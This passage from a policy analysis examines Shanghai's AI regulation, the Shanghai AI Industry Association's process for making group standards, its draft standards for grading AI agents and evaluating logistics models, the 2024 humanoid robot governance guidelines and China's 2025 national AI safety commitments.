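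The national measures go much further than Article 66 of Shanghai's law, since they require a review and refer to national laws for penalties. If the hiring software project falls within their scope, someone would now have to examine the risk of discrimination during development. The software does not clearly fit any category on the list for expert review, so the vendor's own committee could make the final decision.

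### What is left for a city law

Under the national measures, Shanghai can write detailed rules on ethics review, set up service centres, supervise local reviews and organise expert reviews. The measures also allow scientific and technological organisations to write guidelines for their own fields. Shanghai could give its ethics committee a part in the expert reviews, but the measures do not require it to.

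A city can also regulate uses of AI that national rules cover only in general terms, as Shanghai did for hiring in Article 69. Guangzhou evidently still considers local legislation useful. *广州拟为人工智能立法* (Cao and Guo, 2026) describes the city's draft AI regulations, which were open for comment from 17 August to 18 September 2026. The draft would introduce tiered supervision and prohibit, for example, running self-driving or medical AI without an effective way to intervene for safety. It would also set up a centre to help companies with model filing. Shanghai could add similar rules for particular uses, or finally define "high-risk", without contradicting national law.

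No amendment to the Regulations has come to light, and none was before the legislature in autumn 2026. *市人大常委会会议昨起召开* (2026), from the city's Party newspaper Liberation Daily, lists the ten bills at the September session of the legislature's standing committee. The newspaper's 13 November report lists 11 for the session of 18 to 20 November. Neither list includes the Regulations. The Party committee's July resolution called for better legal safeguards for innovation, which could lead to a revision, but it did not mention the Regulations or set a date.

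## The association's standards and voluntary rules, 2022 to 2026

Besides the national and city rules, companies in Shanghai can follow voluntary documents, many of which the association has written or signed.

### The association today

Zhong Junhao is the association's secretary-general. According to the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *Speaker of Round-Table I* (2025), he held the same post at the standardization committee in October 2025 and chaired a research institute for the metaverse and intelligent technology. It is unclear who chairs the association now, how many members it has or how large its budget is.

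The association still works closely with the economy and informatization commission. Under the commission's guidance, it compiled *AI Pioneer*, a collection of AI applications from small and medium-sized companies. It did this with two city bodies for small businesses, one of which was the Shanghai Coordination Office for Promoting the Development of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a leaflet with results for 2025, lists the association, SAITA and the 2019 alliance as separate bodies, which makes it less likely that the association formally replaced the alliance.

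The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *2026年度上海市标准化推进专项资金项目申请指南* (2026) lets organisations registered in Shanghai apply to the city's standards fund for support for a group standard that the government accepted (采信) between January and September 2025. This gives drafters a financial reason to write standards that government departments want to use. It is unknown whether the association has received any of this money.

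Because Zhong works for both the association and the standardization committee, which handles the city's official AI standards, he can notice duplicate projects early and help a successful group standard gain official status. But the official review could become a formality. Companies draft and pay for group standards, Zhong approves them for the association, and he could then be involved again when the committee considers the same text. A company that objected the first time might not expect a fresh hearing. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the committee's members may decide without him.

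### How a group standard is made

The association's trial rules exist in two undated versions. The version with the code T/SAIAS is probably the later one, because the published standards carry that code. Under these rules, a standard goes through six main steps:

1. **Proposal:** any organisation or individual can propose a standard, whether or not they are a member. They submit a proposal form, a draft and a plan for raising the money. The form asks for at least three supporting organisations.
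2. **Project approval:** member representatives and experts assess whether the standard is necessary and feasible. The secretariat announces the projects that pass, so that others can object.
3. **Drafting:** the lead organisation forms a group from at least two organisations, normally with no more than three people from each. It usually has 12 months.
4. **Public comment:** this normally lasts at least 30 days. The drafting group records each comment and how it dealt with it.
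5. **Review:** the secretariat organises a panel of experts and chairs the review, or appoints somebody to do so. At least three quarters of the panel must approve.
6. **Sign-off:** the secretary-general gives final approval and the association publishes the standard. It normally reviews each standard within three years.

In the earlier version, the association's chairman gave final approval. The change gives the secretariat more control, because it already organises the review panel. The later version also added consumer protection, health and national security to the principles that standards must follow.

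The drafting group is supposed to be broadly representative, but the rules reserve no places for consumers or workers. They also do not prevent people who drafted a standard from sitting on the panel that reviews it. A consumer group could propose its own standard, but it would need a plan to pay for it.

Anyone who offers training, testing or certification based on a group standard needs the association's authorisation. This requirement could prevent unqualified firms from selling certificates. It could also bring the association income, although fees are not mentioned in the rules.

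It is unclear how strictly the association follows its own timetable. The Shanghai AI Industry Association's *Classification and coding of status monitoring information for humanoid robots* (2025) is labelled a consultation draft on its cover, which also gives 21 January 2025 as the date of publication and entry into force. The file appeared online around 10 January. The cover date may have been a placeholder, but if it was real, the public had about 11 days to comment.

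### A draft on grading AI agents

In February 2026 the association released a draft standard, *Artificial intelligence—Agent capability grading and evaluation method*, for public comment, the fourth of the six steps above. It covers AI agents, software that can carry out tasks by planning steps and using tools. The spaces for the drafting organisations and individual drafters are blank, so commenters could not see from the draft which companies had written it. It is unclear whether the association later adopted the standard.

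The draft sorts agents into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | Task success rate | Safety control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, basic | Follow single instructions or a preset workflow under human control | Below 70% | Needs outside control throughout |
| L2, assisted | Complete routine tasks within a fixed process | At least 85% | Recognises simple risks in preset situations and carries out basic protective instructions |
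| L3, autonomous | Turn a vague request into a plan and deliver the result alone | At least 95% | Recognises risks in complex situations, starts basic protection and keeps a record |
| L4, collaborative | Set its own task goals, coordinate people and other agents, and improve itself | At least 99% | Works with others to build protection across the whole system |

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time fits neither L1 nor L2, which looks like an oversight.

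The levels cover five areas: perception and understanding, decisions and execution, delivery of results, collaboration and self-improvement, and safety and alignment. The last area includes safety control and alignment with values and with specialist knowledge. At L2, for example, an agent should follow "basic values" in preset situations and avoid simple departures from them. The draft does not define these values, so the tester has to decide what they are.

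To grade an agent, the tester writes questions or tasks for each requirement, preferably at least ten, with a reference answer and a maximum score. The overall score is the agent's total divided by the highest possible total, multiplied by 100:

*T = (Σ tᵢ / Σ tₘₐₓ,ᵢ) × 100*

Here *tᵢ* is the agent's score on item *i* and *tₘₐₓ,ᵢ* is the maximum for that item. The agent passes a level if *T* is above a threshold of at least 80, which the tester sets in advance.

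The draft sets no separate minimum score for safety. If safety and alignment accounted for 20% of the available points, an agent that earned 25% of those points and 95% of the rest would score 81 overall and pass at the lowest permitted threshold. However, testers should deduct points for harmful actions such as maliciously deleting data or leaking private information, and they may fail an agent outright for illegal conduct. They should also raise the threshold for agents with high safety requirements, but the draft does not suggest by how much. An agent that does nothing harmful during the test but fails to recognise most risks could still pass.

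Developers can use the method on their own agents, with their own questions and weights, but under a strict reading of the rules they would need the association's authorisation even for this.

The Shanghai AI Industry Association's earlier draft on nearly the same subject, *Evaluation Metrics and Methods for Intelligent Agents* (November 2025), is more thorough on safety. It includes tests of whether an agent resists malicious prompts, stays within its permissions and refuses illegal or discriminatory instructions. It also covers whether people can review, interrupt and stop the agent, which the February draft does not require. But the November draft sets no pass mark. A combined standard would work better, with the November safety tests and a separate minimum score for them.

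### The other standards

The association numbers its standards in order of publication. A standard on robot training data, published on 16 November 2024, is number 18. The Shanghai AI Industry Association's *Evaluation specification for cloud platform of intelligent computing capability* (2025), published on 12 November 2025, is number 37. That suggests the association published 19 new standards in about a year.

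The share of standards that concern safety or ethics is unknown without a full list, but eight standards and drafts from 2024 to 2026 give a rough idea. Three deal with building data sets for training AI: a general guide, the robot standard and the Shanghai AI Industry Association's *Guidelines for the Construction of Artificial Intelligence for Science Corpora* (2025). The others are the cloud platform standard, the draft on monitoring robots, the two drafts on agents and a draft on AI for logistics. Going by their titles, none of the eight is mainly about safety or ethics, although robot monitoring could help prevent accidents. At least four contain a section on safety or data security.

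The Shanghai AI Industry Association's robot standard, *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (2024), has a chapter on data security that is about a page long. It covers personal information, access controls and confidentiality agreements for staff, but not whether a robot trained on the data would be safe around people. Eighteen organisations drafted the standard, including robot makers, three universities and a data company, and 11 of them were also its first users. Their involvement probably makes the standard more practical, but none of the drafters was a consumer or labour organisation.

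The March 2026 draft of the Shanghai AI Industry Association's *Evaluation Guide for International Logistics Supply Chains Large Model* goes further. Under it, a model should put human life before cost and efficiency, avoid favouring companies because of their size or region, and warn users when information is uncertain. The sample scoring scheme, whose weights testers can change, gives safety and values only 10% of the total. Another 20% is for risk control, but this mostly covers business risks such as tariffs, bad weather and exchange rates. With these weights, a model that scored zero on safety and values but got full marks on everything else would still receive 90 points, well inside the top grade.

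### The city's plan for AI standards

An undated annex to the city's plan for a system of AI standards, *上海市人工智能标准体系建设任务保障措施分工表*, assigns 18 supporting measures to different bodies. The market regulation department coordinates the work and publishes the standards, departments in charge of particular industries propose and apply them, and the standardization committee is to strengthen its technical review. The priorities include large models, agents and robots. Safety governance is one of five broad areas for new standards.

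The annex does not make associations responsible for any of the 18 measures. It mentions them only once, alongside universities, research institutes and companies, as bodies the city should use to encourage innovation and competitiveness. Companies and public institutions, rather than associations, are expected to lead or join the drafting of standards, including group standards.

The plan could still increase the association's influence. The city wants to encourage market-led standards where no official ones exist, and to explore a faster route for turning group standards into national and international ones. The association's rules already encourage such conversions. If the route works, a voluntary document drafted by a few companies could shape what companies all over China have to do, so the membership of the drafting group would matter much more.

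### The humanoid robot guidelines of July 2024

The association's best-known contribution to AI ethics is not a group standard. On 6 July 2024 a legal forum at WAIC released the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance*, with 30 articles in six chapters. Five organisations had signed them:

- the Shanghai Law Society;
- the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Center;
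- the association;
- the standardization committee;
- a research base of the Shanghai courts for digital economy cases, in Jiading district.

Much of the text consists of broad aims, such as human dignity and international cooperation, but some articles are specific. Article 19 requires robots to follow preset rules and procedures, and not to change the goal of a task or the way they carry it out without authorisation. The ban on changing goals is a sensible precaution. The ban on changing methods is harder to apply, because a useful robot has to adjust its movements when, for example, somebody leaves a chair in its path. Presumably the rule allows such adjustments within limits set by people, but the guidelines do not explain this.

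Under Article 22, developers should build in risk warnings and a way to interrupt the robot remotely, for cases where the user cannot control a robot that is breaking the law or ethical norms, or may be about to. This could prevent serious accidents, but the remote stop function needs good security because an attacker who gained access could disable many robots at once.

The February 2026 draft on agents gives its highest level to agents that set their own task goals, which fits awkwardly with Article 19. The two do not formally conflict, because the draft covers only software and an agent can choose goals with its owner's permission. Still, it would help if the association explained how much freedom it thinks a robot running such software should have.

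Accounts differ on who wrote the guidelines. OODA Loop's *China's laws of robotics* (2024) attributes them to five Shanghai-based organisations, while IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* describes the Shanghai Law Society as the leader. The text lists the five only as signatories and names no drafter. Article 29 makes the WAIC legal forum responsible for releasing and revising the guidelines. The Law Society's president, Jiang Ping, hosted the opening of that forum, according to its programme, and one of the society's vice-presidents presented the guidelines there. The society also published the full text. It therefore most likely led the drafting. The association may have contributed, but its signature shows only that it supported the result.

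Article 26 provides for regular publication of a "Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report", with ways for the public to comment. No edition appears to have been published so far. The article names no author for the report and sets no date for the first edition, so none of the five signatories is clearly at fault. Under Article 30, organisations that sign apply the guidelines voluntarily.

### The national safety commitments of 2025

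A year later, WAIC hosted the launch of a broader set of voluntary commitments, but these were national and came from other bodies. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* appeared on 26 July 2025 in the name of the members of CnAISDA, a Chinese network for AI safety and development. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, led the work. The framework expanded on commitments that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a national body, had published in December 2024. CAICT provides the AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general, so Zhong's double role in Shanghai is not unusual in China.

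The framework has seven commitments. Among other things, companies promise to name a person responsible for safety, have specialists try to break their models before release, disclose the models' limitations, and study how people could misuse the most advanced systems. CAICT plans to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing, which the robot guidelines do not provide for.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory represented Shanghai at the launch and presented the framework with CAICT, Tsinghua University and others. CAICT's account does not mention the association. The AIIA has 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. A national body is the more natural choice for safety commitments from leading AI companies across the country.

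### Which legal tasks have a documented result

The association's record on the tasks in the Regulations is uneven:

| Task | Article | Documented result from the association |
|---|---|---|
| Group standards | 8, 37 | Yes: numbering had reached 37 by November 2025 |
| Methods for evaluating AI applications | 49 | Partly: drafts on agents and logistics models, with adoption unconfirmed |
| Robot standards | 42 | Partly: a published standard on training data and a draft on monitoring |
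| Self-regulation | 8 | Partly: signed the humanoid robot guidelines |
| Statistics | 8 | None known |
| Recommended catalogue of algorithm models | 16 | Unclear |
| Guidelines for valuing AI assets | 50 | Unclear |

The introduction to the association's robot data standard mentions two Shanghai guides on grading robots, one of which covers levels of intelligence, but does not identify who issued them. Guides therefore exist for the grading part of the Article 42 task, though the association may not have issued them.

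Government bodies appear to do most of the statistical work. The commission announced that the city's AI industry had passed an estimated 550 billion yuan in 2025, up more than 30% in a year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That is well above the target of 400 billion yuan. At the national level, CAICT led the drafting of two standards that define the AI sector and AI companies for statistical purposes (China Daily, 2026). The association may collect figures from its members for the commission, but it has no prominent statistics of its own.

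The result on self-regulation is weaker than it looks in the table. The robot guidelines apply only to organisations that sign them. They are not a code of conduct for the association's members, and a robot maker takes on no duties just by belonging to an association that signed.
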